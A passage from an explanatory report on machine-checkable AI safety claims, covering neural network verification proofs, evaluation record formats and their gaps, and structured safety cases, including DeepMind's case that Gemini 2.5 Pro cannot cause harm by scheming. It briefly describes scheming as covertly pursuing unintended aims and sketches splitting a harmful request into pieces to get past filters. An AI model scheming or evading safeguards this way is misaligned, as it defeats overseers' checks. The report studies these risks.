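The last two come from the query. The first inequality replaces the ReLU with a straight line above it. Since x0 − x1 lies between −1 and 1, the line rises from 0 to 1 over that range, and max(0, x0 − x1) never exceeds it. Putting the worst case, x0 = 1 and x1 = 0, into the first inequality gives y ≤ 1, so y can't exceed 1.5. A checker only has to confirm that the line is a valid upper bound on the ReLU and do the arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) gives a similar proof for a network with two ReLUs, using exact fractions so that the checker makes no rounding errors. However, the proof assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers,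 while the deployed network rounds its results.

With many ReLUs, the straight lines are often too loose. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases, one where a ReLU's input is negative and one where it isn't, and splits those again if necessary. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the resulting certificate as a tree with a short proof at the end of each branch. The number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so even a small network may have an enormous proof, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025).

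One verifier, Marabou, can already produce such proofs, and Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have written an independent checker for them. The proofs have no shared format yet, but there is a proposal to add one to VNN-LIB. VNN-COMP's organisers call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal. Until proofs are mandatory, the organisers can catch a wrong "unsatisfiable" only if another tool finds a counterexample or they know the answer in advance. Two benchmarks provide queries with known answers. One turns 100 SAT formulas with known answers into networks, and the other includes queries with deliberately planted, hard-to-find counterexamples.

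### Which safety properties fit?

Safety properties fit a standard format best when the system's inputs and outputs are already numbers with a clear meaning. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, takes five numbers that describe the aircraft's situation and gives a score to each of five turn advisories. A rule such as "never advise a left turn when another aircraft is close on the left" translates into limits on the inputs and a comparison between the scores. Verifiers can also prove local robustness, meaning that an image classifier gives the same answer when every pixel changes by at most some small amount.

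A proof of local robustness for one photograph of a stop sign covers only tiny changes to that photograph, not a different photograph or the same sign in the snow. Nobody can write a query for "all pictures of stop signs", because nobody has a mathematical rule that separates those pictures from all others.

The VNN-COMP benchmark closest to chatbots is safeNLP. It has two tiny networks of about 4,000 parameters each. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical questions. The proposers took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. The verifiers' task is to prove that the network gives the right label everywhere in the smallest box containing all those lists. Such a network could serve as a filter in front of a chatbot, but a new wording may fall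 outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

"Does not help with weapons" is much harder to write in a standard format. The inputs would be every possible conversation, and the forbidden outputs would be every text that helps, which nobody knows how to define with inequalities. A developer could train a second network to score texts for danger and, with version 2.0, ask whether any input to the chatbot leads to a high score. Even if a verifier could handle networks that large, the proof would only show that the chatbot's answers never get a high score from the second network, so a dangerous answer that it mistakenly scored low would count as safe.

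The earlier example, "complies with fewer than 1% of harmful requests", doesn't fit the format for a different reason. It is a claim about how common bad inputs are, while a VNN-LIB query is used to check whether one exists.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers think formal specifications should go much further. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Clark Barrett, propose that developers of powerful AI systems should have to supply a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. The safety specification uses that model to define which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification. VNN-LIB has small-scale versions of the last two, but its queries don't cover what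 happens after the network produces its output.

Advocates of formal verification argue that a test covers only the inputs somebody tried, while a proof covers every input, including those an attacker will think of later. An outsider can also check the proof without trusting the developer. Writing a specification forces people to state what they mean by "safe", so others can dispute that definition.

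Today's verifiers are nowhere near able to handle a large language model, but the programme doesn't depend on verifying one. A developer could leave the model unverified and have it supply a proof with each plan or program it produces. A small checker would reject anything without a valid proof, as a SAT checker does with an untrusted solver. AI systems have become very good at writing formal proofs, so this looks more practical now than it did in 2024.

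The harder problem is that the specification may be wrong, as it can be with SAT and Lean proofs. Demarchi and colleagues illustrate VNN-LIB with a car's cruise control. Their formula limits the acceleration to between −3 and 1, but the sentence explaining it gives the range as −1 to 3. A model of the world is much harder to write correctly than a range of two numbers, so people will make worse mistakes in it.

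In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson raises the broader objection that proofs about the physical world can at best cover rough approximations of it. Harm from a chatbot is one example, because it depends on the reader, and nobody has a mathematical model of readers. The same paragraph on growing bacteria may be harmless in a textbook but dangerous in the hands of someone who has every other ingredient for a weapon.

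Supporters can answer that engineers have always worked with approximations, and that a cautious model with wide margins can still rule out disasters. They can also write the specification for a system where harm is easier to define. "Never help with weapons" may be impossible to specify, but "this DNA synthesiser never makes a sequence on this list" is a precise rule about a machine. Even so, the list may be incomplete, and someone could order a dangerous sequence in harmless-looking pieces.

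This answer seems right for systems that act through equipment someone controls, such as aircraft, power grids and laboratory machines. It is much less useful for systems whose output is advice, persuasion or code that a stranger will run elsewhere. For those systems, developers still have to test the model and report what they found.

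## What do the formats for AI evaluation results record?

Two teams can test the same model on the same benchmark and report very different scores. LLaMA 65B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, scored 63.7 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with the evaluation harness HELM and 48.8 with lm-eval-harness. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) use these scores in *Every Eval Ever* to argue for a shared format that records the harness and its settings along with the score.

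### Why harnesses disagree

The rule for finding the final answer in a model's output can cause an even bigger gap than LLaMA's. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer the 1,319 school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark, then scored the same saved answers with three different rules. Taking the last number in each answer gave 90.37% correct, taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%, and a looser search for typical phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%. None of the rules is perfect; for example, if an answer ends "so Ann has 18 apples, 3 more than Tom", the first rule picks 3 instead of 18.

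The limit on answer length can matter even more. In another of Verma's tests, the same model scored 0.08% when the harness cut each answer off after 8 tokens (words or pieces of words), 51.55% with 256 tokens and 93.18% with 1,024.

The inference engine, the software that runs the model, can also change results. Verma cites a 2026 study in which switching only the engine changed the jailbreak success rate by 8.9 percentage points. The study also found that, among papers that ran models locally and released no code, only about 36% named the engine.

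*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audits cybersecurity benchmarks. It scores one set of answers under two rules, then two sets of answers under one rule, to find out which step causes a difference in scores.

A harness does much more when the model works as an agent, because it also supplies the tools, handles errors and decides when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own. The choice of harness can even reverse a ranking. Batzner and colleagues give these results for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research:

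| Model | With Claude Code | With CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 42.2% |

Anthropic found that if a test environment has no spare memory, a momentary spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

Some differences between scores are noise. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that scores by the model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the prompt and temperature. If the true score is 77%, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 points, so scores from 71% to 83% would be unsurprising. A useful record therefore needs the number of questions as well as the settings.

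### One safety claim as a record

The EvalEval Coalition, which describes itself in *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* as a community of more than 500 people, launched the Every Eval Ever format in February 2026. Suppose the developer of M, the model in the earlier example, sends it 300 requests of type C, gets one answer to each and finds that none of the answers complies. Under version 0.2.2 of the schema, the record could look like this:

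```
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "type-c/example/m/1796428800",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1796428800",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Example AI",
    "evaluator_relationship": "first_party"
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "inspect_ai", "version": "0.3.150"},
  "model_info": {"name": "M", "id": "example/m"},
  "evaluation_results": [{
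    "evaluation_name": "type-c-compliance",
    "source_data": {"dataset_name": "type-c", "source_type": "other"},
    "metric_config": {
      "lower_is_better": true, "score_type": "continuous",
      "min_score": 0, "max_score": 1
    },
    "score_details": {
      "score": 0,
      "uncertainty": {
        "num_samples": 300,
        "confidence_interval":
          {"lower": 0, "upper": 0.0099, "confidence_level": 0.95}
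      }
    },
    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": {"temperature": 1.0, "max_tokens": 4096}
    }
  }]
}
```

All seven top-level fields here are compulsory. The `retrieved_timestamp` is the record's creation time, in seconds since 1970. An optional field gives the time of the test itself.

The `source_metadata` block separates results the contributor got by running a test from those copied from a paper or leaderboard. It also records the evaluator's relationship to the model, where "first_party" means that M's developer did the testing. The `eval_library` field records the harness, so it would distinguish the two LLaMA scores.

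The schema requires only a name and an identifier for the model. Optional fields record the service or inference engine that ran it. The schema has no required field for a system prompt or safeguards, so a bare model and the consumer product built on it could have identical `model_info` blocks.

Each result needs the name of the evaluation, the dataset, the metric and the score. The `lower_is_better` field is necessary because 0 is a perfect score if the metric counts harmful answers and the worst possible score if it counts refusals of harmful requests. A metric's name can also be ambiguous. "Perplexity" measures how badly a model predicts a text, and Batzner and colleagues got 5.47 for Llama-2-7B from one program and 8.79 from another. Both programs started from the same total, but one divided it by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words.

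Everything under `uncertainty` and `generation_config` is optional, including agent settings such as tools and time limits. Contributors can put any other information in free-form fields called `additional_details`. Batzner and colleagues made the format this lenient so that the collection could include older results, most of which would fail a stricter standard.

An optional second file has one line per question. For M, each of the 300 lines would hold the request, the answer, the method used to extract the answer, and the verdict. If M were an agent, each line would also hold M's messages and tool calls. The main record can include the file's length and a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file.

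Before a record enters the public collection, a program checks it for missing fields, wrong types and values outside the permitted lists, and warns about likely duplicates. Once the maintainers accept a record, nobody may change it. Anyone who finds a mistake adds a new record, and the old one stays with a pointer to its replacement. This should avoid the trouble SMT-COMP's organisers had matching old results to files since renamed or deleted.

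Few people would write such records by hand, so the project has converters for the logs of HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI, and volunteers have written others for public leaderboards. Conversion can introduce errors. For example, if the lm-eval-harness converter finds no numeric score for a question, it enters 0 and marks the answer incorrect. That is reasonable for an exam-style benchmark, but on a benchmark where 0 means "no harm", a missing result would look like a safe answer.

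The per-question file can expose some of these problems. Batzner and colleagues reran three older models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the results question by question. On one reasoning test, the official answers from the model Pythia were empty, which explained its score of 0. On another, the same instructions had selected different questions.

### What a score of 0 leaves out

M may sometimes comply even if it gave no harmful answers to 300 requests. The 95% upper bound on its compliance rate is the rate p at which M would still refuse all 300 requests 5% of the time. If the answers are independent, (1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p is about 0.99%.

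By the rule of three, if none of n answers is compliant, the upper bound p on the compliance rate is about 3/n. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. With 300 answers the bound is about 1%, so the claim of "fewer than 1%" only just passes. A single compliant answer would raise the bound to almost 1.6%.

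| Answers, none of them compliant | 95% upper bound on the compliance rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The score is 0 in every row. If M's developer deleted the `uncertainty` block, the record would still be valid, but a reader couldn't tell a test of 5 requests from a test of 3,000. Batzner and colleagues calculate that, on average across the 31 source formats in their collection, only 30% of results include the number of samples.

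The bound also depends on the answers being independent. Suppose the developer wrote 30 requests and reworded each one ten times. If M reacts the same way to all ten versions of a request, the test has only 30 independent results and the bound is 9.5%. The record would still give `num_samples` as 300. Someone would have to read the requests in the per-question file to notice the repetition.

Finally, the bound applies to the judge's verdicts, which can be wrong. If the judge misses one compliant answer in five, M's true rate could be as high as 0.99% / 0.8, or about 1.2%. The schema has an optional block for the judge model and its instructions, but the record above omits it, so a reader can't tell whether a person, a language model or a keyword search judged all 300 answers harmless.

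### 229,000 results with many blanks

The collection has grown to about 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models and 2,200 benchmarks, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning all those tests would cost between $221,000 and $368,000 at the prices of mid-range and expensive models, or about $4,000 at the price of a very cheap one.

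The number of models is too high because "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" are counted separately, as are two spellings of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "Human" is counted as a model. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for research papers, and another 12% from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. None of the 25 most common benchmarks is a dedicated safety test, though one, RewardBench, has a safety portion. So far, the collection consists mainly of capability scores that volunteers have gathered from other places.

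Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards, a website that combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and used it to count what was missing. They found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting, 95.6% lacked the maximum answer length, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. Results for agents never included the plan or the limits on time or messages. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for.

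Developers' results included fewer of the basic settings than outsiders' results did. Reuel and colleagues found 180 combinations of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and someone else. The outsiders' results included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included none. Whoever copied the results may have missed some settings, since a developer could have given the temperature in a footnote.

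Independent repetition was also rare, since only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of those the scores differed by more than the researchers' threshold of 5%. The threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so a few of those 94 differences may be no more meaningful than gpt-oss's range of 74% to 80%.

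Safety benchmarks look better on one measure, since developers were the only source for 0.8% of their results, compared with 15.1% for agentic benchmarks. However, the collection can't include safety tests that developers don't publish, and those may matter most in deciding whether to release a model.

### Other formats for parts of the same evaluation

Several other formats overlap with Every Eval Ever or supply information that it lacks.

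| Format | What it describes | What it could hold for the claim about M |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect log | One run of the Inspect AI harness | Settings, software versions, and all 300 requests, answers and verdicts |
| Hugging Face Community Evals | One score on a model's page | The dataset, the task and the value 0 |
| BenchmarkCards | A benchmark, independently of any model | The origin of the requests, the scoring rule and known limitations |
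| Croissant | A dataset | A description of the file of requests |
| STREAM | The account of an evaluation in a developer's report | An explanation in prose |

Inspect logs are the most detailed. Inspect is a testing harness built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and each log contains the task, the model, the software versions, each step of the procedure, the scores and a full trace for every question. Users of a library of ready-made tests for Inspect include AISI, its US counterpart and the evaluation group METR, according to the library's own funding page, Manifund's *Inspect Evals*. But a log exists only if the tester used Inspect, and long logs are hard to read. AISI's *Transect* (2026) introduces a tool that turns an agent's transcript into an interactive report. The tool relies partly on language models to interpret the transcript, and AISI warns that their judgements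 can be wrong, so reviewers still need to check the original passages.

Community Evals, at the other extreme, requires only a dataset, a task and a value for a score to appear on a model's page on Hugging Face. The EvalEval Coalition gives the example of a score of 96.8 on GSM8K, where a free-text note records that the model first saw eight worked examples. A converter can copy scores from Every Eval Ever with a link back to the full record, but it covers only four benchmarks, none of them about safety. Each benchmark has a file in Inspect's format with instructions for running it, so a reader can at least repeat the test.

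BenchmarkCards and Croissant describe what goes into a test but don't record its results. The design and governance of Every Eval Ever are modeled on Croissant's. Auto-BenchmarkCards saves work by using a language model to write the cards from papers and catalogues, but Reuel and colleagues could match cards to only 211 of their 635 benchmarks.

STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, is a checklist for people who write and read reports. Reuel and colleagues class it as a partial framework for reporting, with no schema for the data from a run. Some questions in this area are better answered in prose. For example, if a model does well on a test about viruses, a reader will want to know why that skill would help a real attacker. The answer takes a paragraph, and a program can check that the paragraph is there but can't judge whether it is convincing.

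### What the fields mean, and to whom

The syntax for evaluation results is largely settled. Any program can read a valid record, and the converters fit results from quite different tools into one schema.

The semantics are only partly settled. In July 2026, the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* for version 0.2.2 listed 79 open comments and no resolved ones. Many are replies to other comments, so there are fewer than 79 separate issues, but several concern what a record means. One reviewer asked whether two runs of the same model with different settings should share an `evaluation_id`. Another was unsure whether "data" meant the test questions or the reported results. The format doesn't mark averages over many benchmarks, so "Mean win rate" looks like a single benchmark. When testers used no standard harness, contributors filled in the harness field inconsistently, and reviewers disagreed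 over whether the entry should be "custom" or "unknown".

The maintainers can fix those problems with better definitions, but "harmful" is much harder to define. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model did the right thing, given a specific input. A record can include the judge's instructions, but these are prose, and two careful judges may still disagree about whether advice on safer injection is harmful. Someone also has to decide whether a benchmark of type C requests measures anything that matters outside the test, which depends on the benchmark rather than the file.

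The record also contains no certificate. Recounting the results in the per-question file can confirm only the arithmetic. The checksum shows whether the file has changed since the contributor made the record, but a developer could compute a valid checksum for a file of 300 invented refusals.

### Why would a developer fill one in?

AI companies can release a model without filing an evaluation record, whereas developers of SMT solvers had to support SMT-LIB to enter the 2005 competition. Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good, which everyone needs but nobody has enough reason to build alone. They offer co-authorship for substantial contributions, and organisations that submit through their own Hugging Face account get a checkmark next to their results. These rewards may appeal to academics and small companies, but leading AI companies already get plenty of attention.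 In the May 2026 count, Google DeepMind was the source of 108 results, or 0.05%, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the list of source organisations.

Developers also have reasons to leave fields blank. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out that Anthropic has switched between averaging 5 and 10 trials when reporting GPQA scores. On the maths test AIME, OpenAI took a majority vote over 64 answers for o1 but over 8 for o3. Complete records would make such changes obvious, and developers could face awkward questions about them. On Hugging Face, a model's author can hide other people's results from the model's page. Developers have a stronger reason to withhold details of safety tests, since publishing harmful requests with the models' answers could help attackers.

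Testers can also have legitimate reasons to change the settings. OpenAI recommends that they use the strongest credible setup when they want to know what a system can do, but keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed when they compare two systems. Every Eval Ever doesn't require a field stating which kind of claim a score supports, so a reader could mistake a result from a company's strongest setup for a controlled comparison.

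A reported score can be accurate even when its record is incomplete. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its own runs and found that most matched closely. One exception was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings but couldn't identify which ones, because evaluators often don't report the prompt or the temperature.

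Epoch could make this comparison because outsiders can get GPQA's questions, and each question has one right answer. Outsiders can't repeat a test that uses a private set of harmful requests, so they depend on whichever optional fields the developer fills in.

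## Can the argument that an AI system is safe be written for a machine to check?

An evaluation record gives the results of a test. To justify releasing a model, a developer also needs a safety case, which argues from those results and the model's safeguards that the release is acceptably safe. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965. Other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, have since adopted it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety policies.

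Software can check how a safety argument is structured and whether its evidence is up to date, but people still have to judge whether the argument is good.

### One claim as a tree

The writer of a safety case starts with a top claim and splits it into sub-claims, until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. At each split, the writer also explains why the sub-claims are sufficient. For the claim that model M complies with fewer than 1% of harmful requests of type C, a small tree might look like this:

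```
Goal G1: M complies with fewer than 1% of type C requests
  Context: version 4 of M, as users of the chat website get it
  Strategy: test a sample, then argue that the sample is typical
    Goal G2: M complied with none of 300 test requests
      Solution: the evaluation record
    Goal G3: the judge model recognises compliance
      Solution: a human review of 100 verdicts
    Goal G4: the 300 requests are typical of what users send
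      (undeveloped)
```

The labels come from Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which engineers usually draw as a diagram. A goal is a claim, a strategy is the reasoning that links claims, and a solution is a piece of evidence. "Undeveloped" marks a goal that still needs support. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) calls GSN the most used graphical notation for safety cases. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case written in GSN. The main alternative, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), has much the same structure with different names.

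In this tree, G1 depends heavily on G3 and G4. The upper bound from 300 refusals is 0.99%, so a few mistakes by the judge would undermine the claim.

GSN and CAE help people read an argument. The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body, publishes a format called SACM that lets programs exchange one. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) dates version 1.0 to January 2013 and the current formal version, 2.3, to October 2023; a beta of version 2.4 has been out since September 2026. It includes a machine-readable XML file that defines the kinds of element in a safety case and how they may connect. A SACM file can therefore record that G3 supports G1, but G3 itself will usually still be an English sentence. In an SMT-LIB file, by contrast, the standard defines the meaning of the formula itself.

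### What software can find in the tree

A program that read this tree could report that G4 has no support. If the evaluation record included a hash (a kind of checksum) of the model, the program could compare it with the hash of the version on sale. It could also reject a human review more than six months old and confirm that 0.99% is below 1%. Even routine checks like these are useful. If the developer retrains M, the existing evidence for G2 is about a different model, and someone reading a 200-page document could easily miss that.

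The program can't check whether the 300 requests are typical of what users send. If the developer attached an irrelevant document to G4, the warning would disappear. The program also can't detect a missing branch. For example, this tree has no goal about users who send the same request a hundred times, although repeated attempts can considerably raise the chance of a harmful answer.

A language model could raise both doubts, and *LLMs as Judges* explores using language models to review GSN safety cases. But a language model's approval is much weaker evidence than a verified SAT checker's, because a language model may accept a bad argument that is well written. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to detecting bias in such automated reviews. Such bias could matter a lot if the same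 model helped to write the safety case.

### Safety claims that update themselves

A safety case written by hand goes out of date quickly when developers change their systems every week. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, a paper from the AAAI 2026 conference, proposes the Composable Assurance Framework to keep it current automatically. The framework's basic unit is the Formal Safety Assertion, which has six parts. Zhao's example is about an image classifier:

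| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | `Robustness.Adv.L2` |
| Description | Robustness against small, deliberate changes to an image |
| Metric | Accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of standard attacks |
| Value | 0.85 |
| Evidence | A hash of the model and a link to the test log |
| Context | The model's architecture, the dataset and the software version |

Three kinds of rule then produce new assertions from old ones. Propagation rules apply when a developer changes a component or uses it to make another. For example, an assertion that a dataset contains no personal data is either true or false, but a model trained on the dataset instead gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well it resists attempts to extract its training data. Aggregation rules combine assertions about components that work side by side. Dependency rules make one assertion valid only if others are. In Zhao's example, a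 chatbot counts as "truthful" only if its data has a certificate of accuracy and its search component finds the right documents often enough.

Zhao demonstrates the framework on a chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents. The collection starts with 8,000 documents and an accuracy of 0.95. The developer adds 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80, and the software calculates a new value:

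(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

Next, the developer trains the search component. The software accepts the component's performance scores only if the training log shows that the error measure stayed below 0.05 for the last ten rounds. After release, a monitoring program checks a sample of 1,000 answers and measures an error rate of 5%, up from 2%. Under the developer's policy, the rate must stay below 3%, and the previous version must be restored if the rate exceeds 4%, so the software alerts the engineers and reinstalls the old chatbot.

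Zhao calls this a proof of concept, and it is more a worked example than a trial. The paper doesn't compare the framework with ordinary practice, and its statement that a full check takes seconds is based on counting steps rather than timing them.

The rules also don't account for sampling error or for how often users ask about each group of documents. The 0.92 is correct for the documents, but if half of the users' questions are about the new ones, the relevant figure is 0.875. With 1,000 answers, a measured error rate of 5% has a margin of about 1.4 points either way, so the true rate is clearly above 3% but could be below the 4% that triggers the reinstallation. Zhao suggests adding confidence intervals, along with signed approvals from experts for questions such as ethics that have no simple measure. Software could then block a release that lacked a signature, but it couldn't check whether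 the expert had thought carefully before signing.

### When correct claims combine badly

Zhao illustrates aggregation with two models that vote on an answer, one with a robustness of 0.8 and the other with 0.6. A rule that Zhao calls conservative gives the pair the lower value.

That value can be too high. Suppose testers attack ten images, and the stronger model gets images 1 to 8 right while the weaker one gets images 5 to 10 right. If the pair answers only when both models agree, it can be right only on images 5 to 8, so its robustness is at most 0.4. Both original scores are correct, but each assumes that the model's own answer is final. The rule also assumes that the stronger model is right wherever the weaker one is. The software can't detect the problem, because neither assertion lists the images its model got right.

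A chatbot's safeguards can interact in the same way. In tests that put each harmful request in a single message, a filter may block every request, and the model behind it may refuse every one too. If the developer adds a memory feature, a user can send a request in harmless-looking pieces and ask the model to put them together. Both test results are still accurate, and a checker would still mark both claims as supported.

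SACM lets writers address this in a "binding", which, according to OMG's specification, joins arguments from separate packages. The writer can explain why the arguments fit together but doesn't have to, and someone has to think of the memory feature before they can write about it. Testing the finished system as a whole is probably a better safeguard than any rule for combining scores.

### Templates and a trial on government tenders

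Another approach is to standardise the pieces of the argument. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and sorted what they found into types of claim, argument and evidence. The types of claim are easiest to see with examples about M:

| Type of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Absolute | M is acceptably safe for answering customers' questions |
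| Marginal | M is at least as safe as the previous version |
| Constrained | M is safe when only employees use it, and only with text |
| Capability-limited, by outside controls | M can't connect to the internet |
| Capability-limited, by the model itself | M doesn't know how to make the drugs in question |

An argument might show that several layers of protection all work, that M does no worse than something people already accept, or that the estimated risk is below a threshold. It might also show that engineers found and removed the cause of a failure, that M can't do the harmful thing, or that the developer followed a recognised standard. The evidence is of seven kinds: tests, comparisons with other systems, risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, records from real use, and studies of the model's internal workings.

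Lee and colleagues combine these into four patterns for common problems: hazards that emerge only in testing, tasks with no known right answer, systems that keep changing, and several safety thresholds that may conflict. Each template must include its thresholds or a comparison system, the quality criteria for its evidence, and the events that require a new check. The researchers found these items missing most often. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after release.

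Lee and colleagues tried one pattern on a system for evaluating bids for government contracts. Two people normally score each bid, and the pilot replaced one of them with the language model GPT-4o. Bids have no objectively correct score, so the top claim was a marginal one, that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, two human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and a human and the AI 2.8% of the time. The agreed limit was 5%. They conclude that the process can be safely adopted, with continued monitoring.

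A program would accept this safety case, since 2.8 is below both 3.0 and 5. I would be easy to over-read those numbers, however.

The 0.2-point gap is less than one bid in 200. If each bid counted once, 200 bids would also be too few to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. But the researchers may have counted several scores per bid.

The paper is also unclear about what the 5% limit applies to. It first defines the quantity as the difference between the two processes, then uses the new process's own rate. The new process passes under both definitions, but under the first it would also pass with an inconsistency rate of 7.9%. Consistency also doesn't establish fairness, because if human reviewers favoured well-known suppliers, an AI with the same bias would agree with them more often than an unbiased one would.

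### What reviewers found in a published safety case

Google DeepMind has published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which it argues that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind reasons that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause such harm. Its tests suggest that Gemini lacks these abilities.

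Six outsiders spent about a day a week for three months reviewing DeepMind's safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and others, praises the safety case's clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish it, then lists many faults. Bloomfield helped create the review method, so he has an interest in its success, but readers can check most of the faults themselves.

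One sub-claim is that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. The safety case labels its evidence "threat modelling and examples". A format checker would pass this claim because it has evidence attached. The reviewers read the evidence and found a short paragraph comparing the AI with human employees, with no worked examples.

The reviewers also found counterexamples. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent mistaken orders for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both events were accidents,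 but they show that a single approved change can do great damage without any stealth.

A format could have prevented some of the other faults by requiring definitions. The safety case doesn't define "severe harm", and it doesn't specify whether the "internal deployment" it covers means use by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. A format couldn't have improved the evidence from DeepMind's tests. The reviewers considered that evidence moderate support for the claim that Gemini does badly on those particular tasks, and weak support for the claim that it lacks the dangerous abilities in real use.

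The reviewers couldn't determine whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case to release the model or had written it as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for release decisions, which DeepMind may not have meant it to meet.

### The critique from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think most safety cases for advanced AI start too late. Developers finish a model, test it and argue that it is safe because the tests found nothing seriously wrong. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but an engine is safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its design.

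The researchers also object to how some AI safety cases use the notation. One template attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Software could catch this fault because part of the tree is missing. It would help less against what the researchers call "paper safety", where people write a safety case to confirm a decision they have already made. The researchers take this idea from a 2009 inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft in Afghanistan.

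Instead, they want developers to begin with a list of hazards, before training if possible. The developer removes each hazard or, failing that, makes the harm less likely or less severe. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. For example, a model's knowledge of how to make biological weapons comes partly from its training data, and developers can't remove all of it. They can train the model to refuse requests for that knowledge, add a further safeguard because the training is imperfect, and record who accepted the remaining risk.

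The sample GSN tree covers two hazards: knowledge of weapons of mass destruction, and a model that hides its real aims. Each branch divides the controls by stage into development, release and post-release. Much of this would suit a machine-readable file. Engineers in other industries already keep hazard logs, and a program could easily report any hazard that lacks a control or an owner.

The proposal is still a sketch, and its evidence comes from published research rather than from one real model. Another difficulty, which Lee and colleagues raise, is that developers discover many of an AI system's abilities only after training it, so they can't list every hazard at the start. Feakins and colleagues accept that nobody has settled which hazards such a list should include. They still seem right to start the list early, since a developer who first considers a hazard at release can no longer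 filter the training data. But for AI, developers have to use testing to find many of the hazards as well as to check the controls.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should publish risk reports and concentrate on collecting evidence, because writing safety cases makes people reason worse. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk from the start of development.

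### Do structured notations improve review?

There is little evidence from older industries, and most of it is opinion. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) reports that companies using Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) find safety arguments easier to understand in GSN than in free text, which can be ambiguous and full of cross-references. Some of its authors helped to specify the metamodel, so they are not neutral.

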